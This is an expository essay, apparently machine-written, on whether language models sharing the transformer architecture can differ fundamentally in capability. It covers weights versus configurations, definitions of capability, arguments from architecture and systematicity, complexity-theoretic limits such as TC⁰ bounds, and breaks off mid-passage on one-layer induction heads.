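# Can AI models with the same architecture differ fundamentally in capability?

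## Architecture, weights and what counts as a fundamental difference

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and by repeating that prediction it produces answers, essays and computer code. Nearly all these models share one basic design, the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Yet their abilities range from producing little more than plausible sentences to writing working software.

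Some people make an argument from architecture: if one transformer cannot do a task, or no transformer can, then a larger or better trained transformer cannot do it either. An architecture is the fixed plan of operations by which a network turns input into output, without the numbers that training fills in. Whether the argument works depends on what "same architecture", "cannot" and "fundamental" mean, and people use each of these terms in several ways.

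### How a transformer works

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that the software replaces each token with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. The length of this list is the width of the network. The software also adds in numbers that encode the token's position in the text. The network then handles only these lists, one per token, and passes them through a stack of layers.

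Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer then processes each token's list by itself. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give the arithmetic. For every token *i*, attention multiplies the token's list by three tables of learned numbers and so obtains three new lists: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then scores the query of token *i* against the key of each token *j*, and turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

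sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d,  αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Here d is the length of the key lists. Each value vⱼ is multiplied by its share αᵢⱼ, and the products are added together. Another learned table converts this sum back to the full width, and token *i* receives the result. In a model that writes text, *j* covers only token *i* and the tokens before it. A layer contains several such units side by side, called heads, and training can give them different functions. Jurafsky and Martin show a head that links the word "her" to an earlier "she".

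The feed-forward sublayer multiplies each token's list by a table of learned numbers, sets negative results to zero (many models use a smoother rule), and multiplies the result by a second table. Both sublayers add their output to their input instead of replacing it, so later layers can build on what earlier layers computed.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it yields one token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the network reads "so long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. A sampling rule picks one of them, say "all". The program appends it to the text and runs the network again, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Every pass goes through the same number of layers, however hard the question, so a model can take more steps in sequence only by writing more tokens. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate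 tokens that a model writes and then reads back before it answers.

### How training sets the weights

The weights are the learned numbers in all these tables, and they start out random. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token at each point in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. The loss is the average prediction error. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

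A model that has only been pretrained continues text well but follows requests badly. In an early example given by Jurafsky and Martin, a GPT model asked to translate "The small dog" into French produced "The small dog crossed the road." Developers address such failures in post-training. They train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, and then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, and the algorithm makes those that earn a reward more probable. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the answer and assign the reward.

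All these stages change the weights but not the architecture. A prompt changes neither. Worked examples in a prompt can improve the answers a good deal, but only until the conversation ends.

### Three meanings of "same architecture"

Engineers store a model's architecture and weights in separate files. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the documentation for a widely used software library, describes one file that defines the layers and their operations, a second that lists sizes such as the number of layers, and a checkpoint that holds the weights. A network built from only the first two has random weights and gives no meaningful output until someone trains it. According to the documentation, people use "model" for both the architecture and the checkpoint, which can cause confusion.

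Two models can be "the same" in three ways. They may belong to the same family, which means they follow the same plan of operations, possibly at different sizes. They may share a configuration, which is the plan with its sizes fixed. Or they may have the same weights, in which case they are one model, and any difference in behaviour comes from the prompt, random sampling, or the tools around the model.

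A single model family can include many configurations. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, the largest usually called GPT-2 XL (Radford, Wu et al., 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*), and GPT-3 in eight (Brown, Mann et al., 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*).

| Model | Layers | Width | Weights | Longest input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | 12 | 768 | 117 million | 1,024 |
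| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1.54 billion | 1,024 |
| GPT-3 Small | 12 | 768 | 125 million | 2,048 |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 175 billion | 2,048 |

Brown and colleagues say GPT-3 uses the architecture of GPT-2 with one exception, which is that in some layers each token draws only on a band of nearby tokens. The other differences in the table are of size. In a layer of width *d*, attention uses about 4*d*² weights, and the feed-forward part, whose inner width is 4*d*, uses about 8*d*². A network with *L* layers therefore has roughly 12*Ld*² weights, plus its embeddings. The formula gives 1.5 billion for GPT-2 XL and 174 billion for GPT-3. GPT-3 has twice as many layers and 7.7 times the width, which gives it more than 110 times the weights. The two models therefore share an architecture if the word means a family of designs, but not if it means an exact configuration, including the number and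 width of the layers.

GPT-3 Small and the smallest GPT-2 have nearly the same configuration. They have the same number of layers and the same width, but their attention patterns and input lengths differ. They are still separate models with different weights. GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of web pages, while GPT-3 Small learned from 300 billion tokens of web text, books and Wikipedia.

Whether two models belong to the same architectural family depends partly on how closely one looks. Raschka, a writer on machine learning, compares the GPT design with Llama, Qwen and Gemma, three newer lines of models with public weights. All of them stack attention and feed-forward layers and predict the next token, but the newer models encode position differently from the older GPT models, use a different rule to rescale the numbers between layers, and share keys and values between attention heads. He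 considers the designs closely related. Labels such as "instruct" and "reasoning" usually describe how developers trained a model, and released models with different labels may have the same configuration.

### Four levels of ability

The word "cannot" needs the same care, because a model's failure to add two ten-digit numbers could have any of four causes. First, there may be no setting of the weights in its configuration that would make the network add correctly. That would be a limit of expressivity, the range of functions that some setting of the weights could compute, and establishing such a limit requires a proof. Second, suitable weights may exist, but training may not find them from a random start with the available data and computing power. That would be a limit of learnability. Third, training may have found such weights in other models of the same configuration but not in this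 one. Fourth, the model's weights may already support addition, but the wording of the request fails to bring it out. Drawing out such an ability by prompting or light training is called elicitation.

Each of these levels implies the ones below it. If a model reliably adds when asked, its weights support addition, so training can find such weights and they must exist. The reverse inferences do not hold. A model may answer incorrectly even though its weights support the ability, and further or different training might produce an ability that a model lacks. However, a proof that no weights support an ability rules out every higher level, under the proof's assumptions.

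A model may show much less ability than it has. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions. It answered 14.4% correctly with only an instruction in the prompt, 25.3% with one worked example, and 41.5% with a prompt filled with examples. The weights were the same throughout. The researchers suggest that the examples helped GPT-3 adapt to questions, or a style of answer, unlike its training text. Testing with only the instruction would have measured about a third of the knowledge GPT-3 could show.

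The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define a model as an architecture together with its weights. They treat the prompt, the sampling rule and the tokenization as background conditions outside the model. On this view, a capability belongs to an architecture with a particular set of weights rather than to the architecture alone. Further training therefore produces a new model, whose capabilities need to be assessed again.

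Harding and Sharadin hold that a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They think the more natural definition, which requires only reliable success under some background conditions, is too generous. A man who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries can sort that collection perfectly without being able to detect forgeries. Likewise, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer "What is 23 + 34?" correctly without adding anything.

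They call this "trying" for short and do not claim that a model has intentions. They check for it behaviourally by changing the input. If a model is adding, its output should change when 24 replaces 23 but stay the same when "the sum of 23 and 34" replaces "23 + 34". An output that passes both checks counts as an attempt at addition even if the answer is wrong, and whether the model can add depends on how often its attempts succeed.

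The paper discusses a weakness in this definition. If post-training made a model refuse a task under every possible prompt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so under the definition it would have an ability that nobody could ever observe. The paper's proposed fix is to require that some action be open to the model, with a real probability of occurring, that would lead to it doing the task. It is also hard in practice to show that a model lacks an ability. One good prompt can show that a model is able to do something, but showing that it isn't would require testing every prompt, and evaluators try only a handful. A careful claim about a capability therefore specifies the prompt, the tools and the number of tokens the model may use.

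Testing models under identical conditions does not guarantee a fair comparison either. LAMBADA is a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. When Brown and colleagues presented it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several examples, accuracy rose by about 10 points for GPT-3 and fell by almost 20 for their smallest model. Harding and Sharadin propose comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best, as long as it is still attempting the task.

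### When a difference is one of kind

Two models may differ in what they can do without differing fundamentally. One way to define a fundamental difference is that the weaker model fails at a task whatever the prompt and however much effort goes into eliciting the ability, while the stronger one succeeds reliably. This is close to what most people mean, but "effort" needs a limit, since enough further training turns the weaker model into a different model. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if very little training brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it. Scores also tend to rise gradually. The four sizes of GPT-2 got 46%, 55%, 60% and 63% right on LAMBADA, with no apparent shift from inability to ability.

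Another approach compares the algorithms that the weights carry out, rather than scores. A network that has stored the sums of all two-digit numbers and a network that carries digits from column to column give the same answers up to 99 + 99, but their answers would differ on longer numbers. Similarly, BERT, an earlier transformer from Google, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but McCoy and colleagues, whose work Harding and Sharadin discuss, traced much of this to shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. BERT's performance dropped on examples built to defeat the shortcuts. Behaviour alone often cannot distinguish two algorithms, so this approach may require looking inside the network. The result also depends on how finely one describes an algorithm, and there is no agreed standard for that.

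Theorists of computation apply a stricter standard, comparing kinds of machine by the class of problems each can solve as inputs grow without limit. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey results that place transformers among classes of circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. These results allow any constant number of layers, so the same analysis covers GPT-2 XL with 48 layers and GPT-3 with 96, and the two do not differ in kind. Letting transformers write a chain of thought does create a difference in kind, because it makes them strictly more powerful. By this standard, running the same weights with and without a chain of thought can make a deeper difference than a hundredfold change in size. However, the proven limits concern inputs of unbounded length. A real model accepts inputs only up to a fixed size, and it may solve a problem outside the class at every length anyone tries.

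People who disagree about whether two models differ fundamentally can both be right, because they often apply different tests without saying so. Someone who holds that scale made GPT-3 a different kind of system from GPT-2 may be thinking of tasks at which one succeeds and the other fails. Someone who replies that both are just transformers is relying on the class of problems the architecture can solve, or just on the shared name.

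## The argument from architecture and its main forms

The simplest argument from architecture is that if one transformer fails at something, another will too, just because both are transformers. Other versions are based on a property of the design, such as the amount of computation in a forward pass, or on the task developers train the network on. Each version needs different evidence, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

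### From one model's failure to another's

The argument from sameness runs as follows.

1. A weaker model lacks some ability.
2. A stronger model has the same architecture.
3. Therefore the stronger model lacks the ability too, however good its answers look.

Few people defend this argument in its bare form. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021) reached a similar conclusion through a longer argument in *larger language models may disappoint you*. The post forecast that future language models would have a large impact but be banal. They would automate routine language work but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. On this view, scaling mostly removes noise, so a larger model does reliably what the smallest GPT-2 already does some of the time.

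nostalgebraist disagreed with scaling enthusiasts only on a narrow point, and accepted that the loss would keep falling as developers added data and computing power, perhaps until only the true randomness of text was left. nostalgebraist also accepted that a perfect predictor of text would need a large share of all human abilities, but doubted that each feasible increase in scale would make models smarter by enough to matter.

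Part of the evidence was that GPT-3, with worked examples in its prompt, did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a transformer 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. The abilities that impressed people therefore had not first appeared at GPT-3's size. A larger model's better score can also reflect improvement at the task, at guessing which task the tester has in mind, or both. Another blogger, janus, found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it often had not attempted a translation. But nostalgebraist pointed out that if prompting hides so much ability, GPT-3 might have been far more capable than its scores suggested, which complicates the BERT comparison.

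Another reason came from the loss, which penalises a model most where its predictions are worst. Training should therefore use any added capacity to improve the weakest skills first, spreading ability as evenly as possible. Skills would then grow gradually, so a model would seem to understand something 10% of the time, then 11%, with no sudden jump.

*larger language models may disappoint you* gives an architectural reason only in its comments, where the author argued that transformers are very good at storing text in compressed form but poor at search and recursion. Even a simple routine has to be spread over several layers or attention heads, and a network has few of them. The author therefore expected models to go on imitating abstract reasoning from memory for a long time, but added that at a large enough scale they would have to "do the right thing" or stop improving. This argument implies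 that the architecture makes reasoning difficult but not impossible.

In the same discussion, janus objected that smooth improvement can produce an abrupt change in what a model can do. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. At 99% per token the probability is 0.37, and at 99.9% it is 0.90. Removing noise can therefore turn a system that almost never finishes a task into one that usually does. The author had not seen this argument before and thought it might explain why arithmetic had appeared so suddenly in GPT-3.

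By the time the post came out in November 2021, nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed it. One added note cites early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, in which performance on two of the four tasks shown jumped at around 100 billion weights. A year later, in *gpt-4 prediction* (2022), nostalgebraist accepted that some abilities stay at zero and then switch on, in an unpredictable order. No GPT could then read Morse code, but nostalgebraist expected that one would at some scale. Nostalgebraist still predicted little practical use for GPT-4, arguing mainly that nobody yet knew how to put such models to work. That argument concerns users and products and doesn't depend on the architecture.

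The 2021 forecast was wrong about what language models would be able to do. It predicted that little would come of abstract reasoning in these models, but by 2026 they were helping to prove open problems in mathematics. Their success shows that GPT-2's failures were a poor guide to what later language models could do. It does not show that size alone would have been enough, because recent models also differ from GPT-2 in their training and, where known, in details of their design.

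The bare argument from architecture holds that if one model cannot do something, another model with the same architecture cannot do it either. But a network with GPT-3's exact configuration and random weights cannot write a sentence, so by this argument GPT-3 could not write one either. The same reasoning also implies that the untrained network can answer questions, because GPT-3 can. Both conclusions are false, so a shared architecture alone does not show that two models have the same abilities.

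To repair the argument, one has to add that the weaker model fails because of its architecture, not its weights or the prompt. But then the argument no longer needs the weaker model, because an architecture that rules out the ability rules it out for every model with that architecture.

### From the design to every possible network

The argument from impossibility makes that claim directly.

1. No network with this architecture can do a certain task, whatever its weights.
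2. A given model has this architecture.
3. Therefore the model cannot do the task.

This reasoning is valid. If the first premise covers networks of every size, then neither a larger network nor better training will help. The only difficulty is establishing that premise for a task people care about.

The most famous argument from architecture is decades older than the transformer. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) criticised connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind as a network of simple units with weighted connections. They started from the observation that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and vice versa.

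Goodale and Mascarenhas restate the argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026). In a symbolic system, the thought that Ann introduced Bill to Claire has a form such as I(a, b, c), with a symbol for the relation and one for each person. A system that can build this already has everything it needs to build I(b, a, c), the thought that Bill introduced Ann to Claire. The same need not be true of a network, since it need not represent Ann, Bill and Claire as separate parts. For example, if a language had just four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, a network could store them as four unrelated items and handle each one perfectly. But such a list would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences rather than only three.

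Fodor and Pylyshyn's original complaint was about explanation. They granted that a network could implement a symbolic system, and such a network would behave systematically. *Systematicity redux* puts their challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is an inadequate theory of the mind, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of symbols, it is no alternative to the symbolic theory. Neither half implies that a network must fail at any task. To get an argument from architecture about today's models, one has to replace the claim that the design does not guarantee systematic behaviour with the claim that the design prevents it, and the 1988 argument does not support this stronger claim.

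The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied at the time. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, he agreed that symbolic systems get systematicity almost for free and that networks need considerable ingenuity to achieve it, and he then proposed a way to do it. Each person or thing gets a list of numbers, the filler, and each position in a sentence gets another, the role. The network binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other (a tensor product, written ⊗), and adds up the results:

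"John loves Mary" = John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ loved

If the role lists are at right angles to each other and have length one, multiplying the sum by the list for "lover" gives back exactly the list for John. Swapping the fillers gives "Mary loves John" using the same operations. Although the representation consists only of numbers, a network can recover and rearrange its parts.

Symbols may also not guarantee systematicity, as the argument needs them to. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts an objection by Aizawa. A machine that computes over the words "John", "Mary" and "loves" may follow a program that never produces "Mary loves John", so having reusable parts does not entail using them systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one can build such a system, for instance by barring one symbol from certain positions, but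 they argue that the restriction requires an extra rule, whereas a network can have such gaps without one. The two kinds of system therefore differ in what they do by default. This difference helps in choosing between theories of the mind, but it gives little reason to expect a particular trained network to fail.

### A standard transformer with different training

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested how much training could do. They invented small languages in which some words stand for coloured circles and others for operations on them. In one, "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue one, "fep" makes the circle before it appear three times, and "kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it. "Dax fep" therefore means red, red, red, and "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and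 then interpreted 10 new instructions, some longer than any they had seen. Their answers matched the rules exactly in 80.7% of cases.

The network was an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights. The researchers trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated rules, so memorising word meanings was useless. In every episode the network received study examples and a new instruction as one input, and had to work out the meanings from the examples. The researchers call this method meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. The weights stayed fixed during the test.

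In the most systematic run, the network's most probable response to every instruction was correct. When the researchers sampled from its responses, 82.4% were correct. This is close to the human figure, but the match is less striking because the training data deliberately included typical human errors at about the rate people make them. The comparison between training methods is more informative. Lake and Baroni trained the same type of transformer with and without MLC on SCAN and COGS, two existing tests of whether a network can combine known words in new ways. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

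| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, familiar kinds of instruction | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN, new uses of "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| COGS, new uses of words | 6.08 | 0.87 |

For these longer inputs, the researchers also changed how the MLC network processed its study examples, so the two columns do not perfectly isolate the effect of training. Even so, one transformer's 99% error rate did not mean that transformers in general could not do the task. The MLC network failed every time on instructions that needed longer outputs and on three types of new sentence structure. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes as a whole, but that it will not by itself enable a standard network to handle episodes unlike them.

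Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) consider even this generous. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, they checked the 200 validation episodes and found that 179 used a combination of operations already present in training, if one ignores which words and colours stood for what. They also ran the published network ten times on each test episode. It answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of the instructions correctly in its three worst episodes, and in the worst one it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice".

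Goodale and Mascarenhas examined the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They kept the rules of the original test and generated 100 new instructions, trying each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of them, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. For one instruction, accuracy was 62% when green was the colour the network had seen only in isolation, and 16% when it was yellow. Training had included operations that produce between two and eight circles, and the network could not learn from examples to repeat something once or nine times. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks without any rules of length four, and these could not reliably handle that length despite having trained on lengths three and five.

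A person who understood the rules would presumably not have trouble with yellow, though the critics did not test people on their new instructions. Their results are good evidence that this network had not learned the general rule, but much weaker evidence about transformers, because they concern the weights that one training method found. The explanatory challenge also remains, since Lake and Baroni themselves attribute the network's systematic behaviour to its training data, not its architecture. The 2025 review *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* concludes that a gap between networks and people remains in this area but is smaller than ever. If the architecture had ruled out systematic behaviour, training should not have been able to narrow the gap.

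### From a limit per token to a limit on the answer

A more recent argument for impossibility relies on counting operations. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that language models cannot carry out, or even check, tasks above a certain complexity. The argument has four steps.

1. Given an input of N tokens, a model of width d performs about N²·d operations, whatever the input says.
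2. By the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965, allowing a computer more time lets it solve problems that it cannot solve within a smaller limit. Some problems therefore need more than N²·d operations.
3. A user can describe such a problem in a prompt.
4. Therefore the model cannot solve it correctly, and neither can an agent that relies on the model.

The first step is sound for a single forward pass. Attention compares every token with every other, so N tokens require about N² comparisons of lists of d numbers. Sikka and Sikka gave a small Llama model two unrelated prompts of 17 tokens each, and it performed 109 billion operations for each. The theorem in the second step is also correct.

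The problem lies between the second and fourth steps. Producing one token takes N²·d operations, but an answer usually has many tokens. If a model writes T tokens, each pass reads the prompt plus everything written so far. Even when the software stores and reuses its earlier results, the whole answer takes about (N + T)²·d operations. An answer of N² tokens, for example, takes roughly N⁴·d operations, well above the cubic complexity at which Sikka and Sikka say that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate". The time hierarchy theorem applies to a machine with a fixed limit on its total running time, and a language model has such a limit only if something limits the length of its answer.

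The problem appears in their first example, where a model must list every string of length k that can be made from two tokens. There are 2ᵏ such strings, so the task takes at least 2ᵏ steps, which for large k is far more than N²·d. But a model that lists them all also writes at least 2ᵏ tokens and runs a forward pass for each, so its computation grows with the list. The operation count therefore does not show that the model must fail, though it may well lose its place or run out of room.

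Another example is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ steps by the usual method. If the matrices are in the prompt, they contain 2n² numbers, so N is at least 2n². A single pass then performs at least 4n⁴·d operations, which is more than n³. Counting operations therefore does not rule out that a transformer can multiply matrices in one pass, though it does not prove it, because the operations also have to happen in a suitable order and a pass has a fixed number of layers.

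The claim about checking has a similar weakness. Sikka and Sikka calculate that a checker would have to compare about 10¹⁷ routes to confirm the shortest route through 20 cities. This assumes that the checker may not use bounds, heuristics or other shortcuts, so the limit applies only to checking by comparing every route. Many other problems are far easier to check than to solve. For example, one can check a proposed factorisation of a large number by multiplying the factors.

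They also consider models that write a long chain of thought before answering, and argue that this does not help, for two reasons. The first is that the basic operation still has the same complexity. Here they again infer a limit on the whole answer from a limit on one token, and they overlook that intermediate tokens change what a transformer can compute. The second is that the number of tokens allowed for reasoning is far too small for many complex tasks. This argument is better, and it is certainly right for some tasks. In the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle they mention, moving n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks require more than a million. A model that has to write out each move will exceed any ordinary allowance. But raising the allowance relaxes this limit without changing the architecture or the weights.

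Sikka and Sikka restrict their result to individual models. They concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and they also mention systems that combine a model with other, more rigorous components. But several models working together may be several runs of the same weights, each reading what another wrote. If that can raise the limit, it is hard to see why one model reading its own earlier text could not. The argument then applies only to answers that a model must give at once, after a fixed number of tokens. Within that restriction, there are problems that no transformer solves for every input, although showing which familiar tasks are among them takes more careful proofs.

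### From next-token prediction to a lack of reasoning

Some critics consider a network's design less important than what it learns to do. The argument from process can be written like this.

1. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token.
2. A network trained in this way learns only which words tend to follow which.
3. Reasoning requires something else, such as a model of how the world works.
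4. Therefore a language model does not reason, whatever its size.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, has defended a cautious version of the argument. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (Scott Alexander, 2022) points out that later GPT models quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed, and quotes his response. Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to get any given example right, but he saw no reason to think that it had overcome the underlying problem, a lack of cognitive models of the world. He attributed the improvement mainly to more data about how people use sequences of words. This is a judgement about the evidence available at the time, and it implies that no such model could ever reason only if one adds the second premise.

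That premise rests on confusing how success is measured with how it is achieved. The loss depends only on the probabilities a network assigns to the next token, not on how it computes them. A network that has stored a set of sums and one that adds by carrying digits would have the same loss on those sums. But there are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many to store, so a network that predicted such sums reliably would need some procedure for calculating them.

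Enthusiasts extend this reasoning to all of human writing. In the version that nostalgebraist sets out and accepts, a model that could not write an advanced mathematics textbook, or reproduce the arguments of leading economists at a round table, would lose some accuracy in prediction. Training to reduce the loss would therefore favor acquiring those skills. But real training stops well short of the perfect predictor this argument describes. The post quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, himself an enthusiast, who says that many algorithms are universal in theory but useless in practice, and that learning to reason from text might have required more text than exists. So the reply to the argument from process removes a supposed obstacle, but it does not show that training produces reasoning.

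The first premise has also become less accurate. Developers now train many models further by reinforcement learning, which may reward a correct final answer regardless of how the model reaches it. Such a model still produces one token at a time, but predicting human text is no longer its only training objective.

Another objection to next-token models is that they commit to each token as they write it. In the comments under *larger language models may disappoint you*, the author compares reasoning to a game between a part of the mind that babbles and a part that criticises. The critic can reject a whole train of thought before the person commits to it. With a GPT model, by the time an argument has visibly gone wrong, it is already in the text. This is a handicap, but the model can still write that a step was mistaken and try another, if training has produced weights that allow it to notice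 the mistake.

An experiment by janus, described in the same discussion, shows how hard it is to tell from a model's behaviour which method it uses. GPT-3 correctly sorted a list of five whole numbers 28% of the time when asked in plain English, 50% when given ten worked examples, and 76% when given a prompt in the style of Python documentation with no examples. From these results, janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned the deep pattern needed for sorting but often failed to access it. According to nostalgebraist, the model probably contained no sorting algorithm, only compressed memories of many programming tutorials whose average usually came out in the right order. Both accounts fit the three scores, and both are compatible with training only to predict the next token.

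## What proofs establish about a fixed architecture

To show that the transformer architecture itself rules out a capability, one must identify a task that no transformer can do, whatever its weights. Counting operations, as Sikka and Sikka did, does not identify such a task. Theorists have made more progress by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. They have proved limits on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass, although these limits are narrower than they first appear.

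### Circuits of constant depth

A circuit takes n bits, passes them through gates, and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one for each n, and ask how size and depth grow with n.

Kolaitis and Sengupta use two classes of problems, AC⁰ and TC⁰. A problem in AC⁰ can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input length n grows and whose size grows no faster than some power of n. The circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, and the AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

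Majority gates provably let these circuits compute more. AC⁰ circuits, which lack them, cannot decide whether most of the bits are 1 or whether the number of ones is odd (the parity problem). A circuit with majority gates can compute parity in only a few levels. Padding a majority gate with constant inputs turns it into a test of whether at least k of the n bits are 1. The input has exactly k ones if it passes the test for k and fails the test for k + 1, and an OR over all odd values of k gives the answer. Longer inputs require more of these tests, but the tests run in parallel, so the depth stays the same.

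A forward pass also has constant depth, and the proof that it stays within TC⁰ replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. The proof assumes logarithmic precision, which means the number of bits in each stored number grows in proportion to log n. A constant-depth circuit can add, multiply or divide two such numbers. Attention is harder because it averages over as many as n tokens, and adding n numbers in constant depth requires majority gates. Each layer therefore becomes a constant-depth circuit, and the full stack also has constant depth because the number of layers does not depend on n. The weights enter only as constants in the circuit, so the result holds whatever their values.

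Extra width does not raise this limit. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a proof by Li and colleagues that transformers of constant depth and logarithmic precision compute exactly the problems in TC⁰ if their width can grow as a power of n. If precision is instead fixed at a constant number of bits, transformers can compute only problems in the smaller class AC⁰, because a token cannot spread its attention evenly over a growing input without the shares eventually rounding to zero.

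### Tracking five objects

Suppose that five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and the task is to give their final order after a list of n swaps. Swapping places 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 3 turns ABCDE into BACDE, then BECDA, then CEBDA. A person would make the swaps one at a time and would only have to remember the current order, which is one of 120 possibilities. A transformer that must answer in a single forward pass cannot do this for a long list, because it has the same number of layers for ten swaps as for ten thousand.

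A quicker method uses the fact that two consecutive swaps combine into one rearrangement, whatever the starting order. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about log₂ n rounds for n swaps, or about ten for 1,000. NC¹ is the class of problems solvable by circuits of this kind, which have depth proportional to log n and gates that read at most two inputs. It includes all of TC⁰.

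In 1989 David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if TC⁰ circuits could do it, they could do everything in NC¹. Unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, therefore, no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can track five objects through n swaps for every n in one forward pass. The argument needs at least five objects, because TC⁰ circuits can track two, three or four. With two, the task is just parity.

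Most specialists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) still treated this as a conjecture in October 2026. Lower bounds on circuits have been very hard to prove, though AI may be changing that. *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* (Fakti.bg, 2026) reports that two researchers noticed an argument in an OpenAI preprint that circuits need more than linear size to check a list for duplicates. Specialists were still checking the argument in early December. It concerns circuit size, not depth, and would not settle whether TC⁰ equals NC¹.

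### One model for every input length

If the conjecture is true, every setting of the weights makes a mistake at some number of swaps, but there may be no single number at which they all do. The argument from architecture usually depends on there being such a number, because people apply the argument to tasks of ordinary length.

The theorem gives no reason to doubt that some setting of GPT-3's weights could track five objects through any list of swaps that fits in its 2,048-token context. Even if every token named one swap, repeatedly combining the swaps in pairs would take 11 rounds, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. For a short enough list, a large network could even store every answer. The trained GPT-3 may still fail, but that would be because of its weights or its prompt.

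Precision provides a similar example. Real networks store numbers in a fixed number of bits, often 16, so strictly they belong in AC⁰, which excludes majority. Yet Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers, partly in 16-bit arithmetic, that decided majority on 256-bit inputs, and some of these had trained on inputs of no more than 32 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns inputs of unlimited length.

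Success in the theorem also requires a correct answer to every input, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time at every length does not contradict it.

Two models with the same configuration have the same upper limit of this kind, but they need not have any of the same abilities below it. If the conjecture holds, we can predict from the bound that no successor with the same fixed depth will track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass. But the bound gives us no reason to infer that because one model loses track after 20 swaps, another will too.

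### More layers and a different kind of attention

Adding layers to a transformer extends what it can compute in a way that adding width does not. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2025 that transformers can track five objects if the number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. The same growth lets them decide whether a path connects two points in a graph, another task that seems to lie beyond constant depth. Each additional round of combining swaps in pairs doubles the number of swaps a network can handle, so a developer can reach much longer inputs by adding a few layers while staying within the same family of designs.

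One extra layer can matter even for a simple task. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Two layers can do this easily. The first layer stores the previous token at each position. In the second layer, the last position attends to a position whose stored token matches the current token, and copies the token there.

Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky proved in 2024 that one layer is not enough unless the network is enormous. Their argument treats the network as two people who share an input. One person knows the n symbols that might be the answer. The other knows which of them the last token has to copy. In a single layer, the first person's symbols reach the last token only as a sum for each head, which amounts to a message of roughly

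number of heads × width of each head × bits per number.

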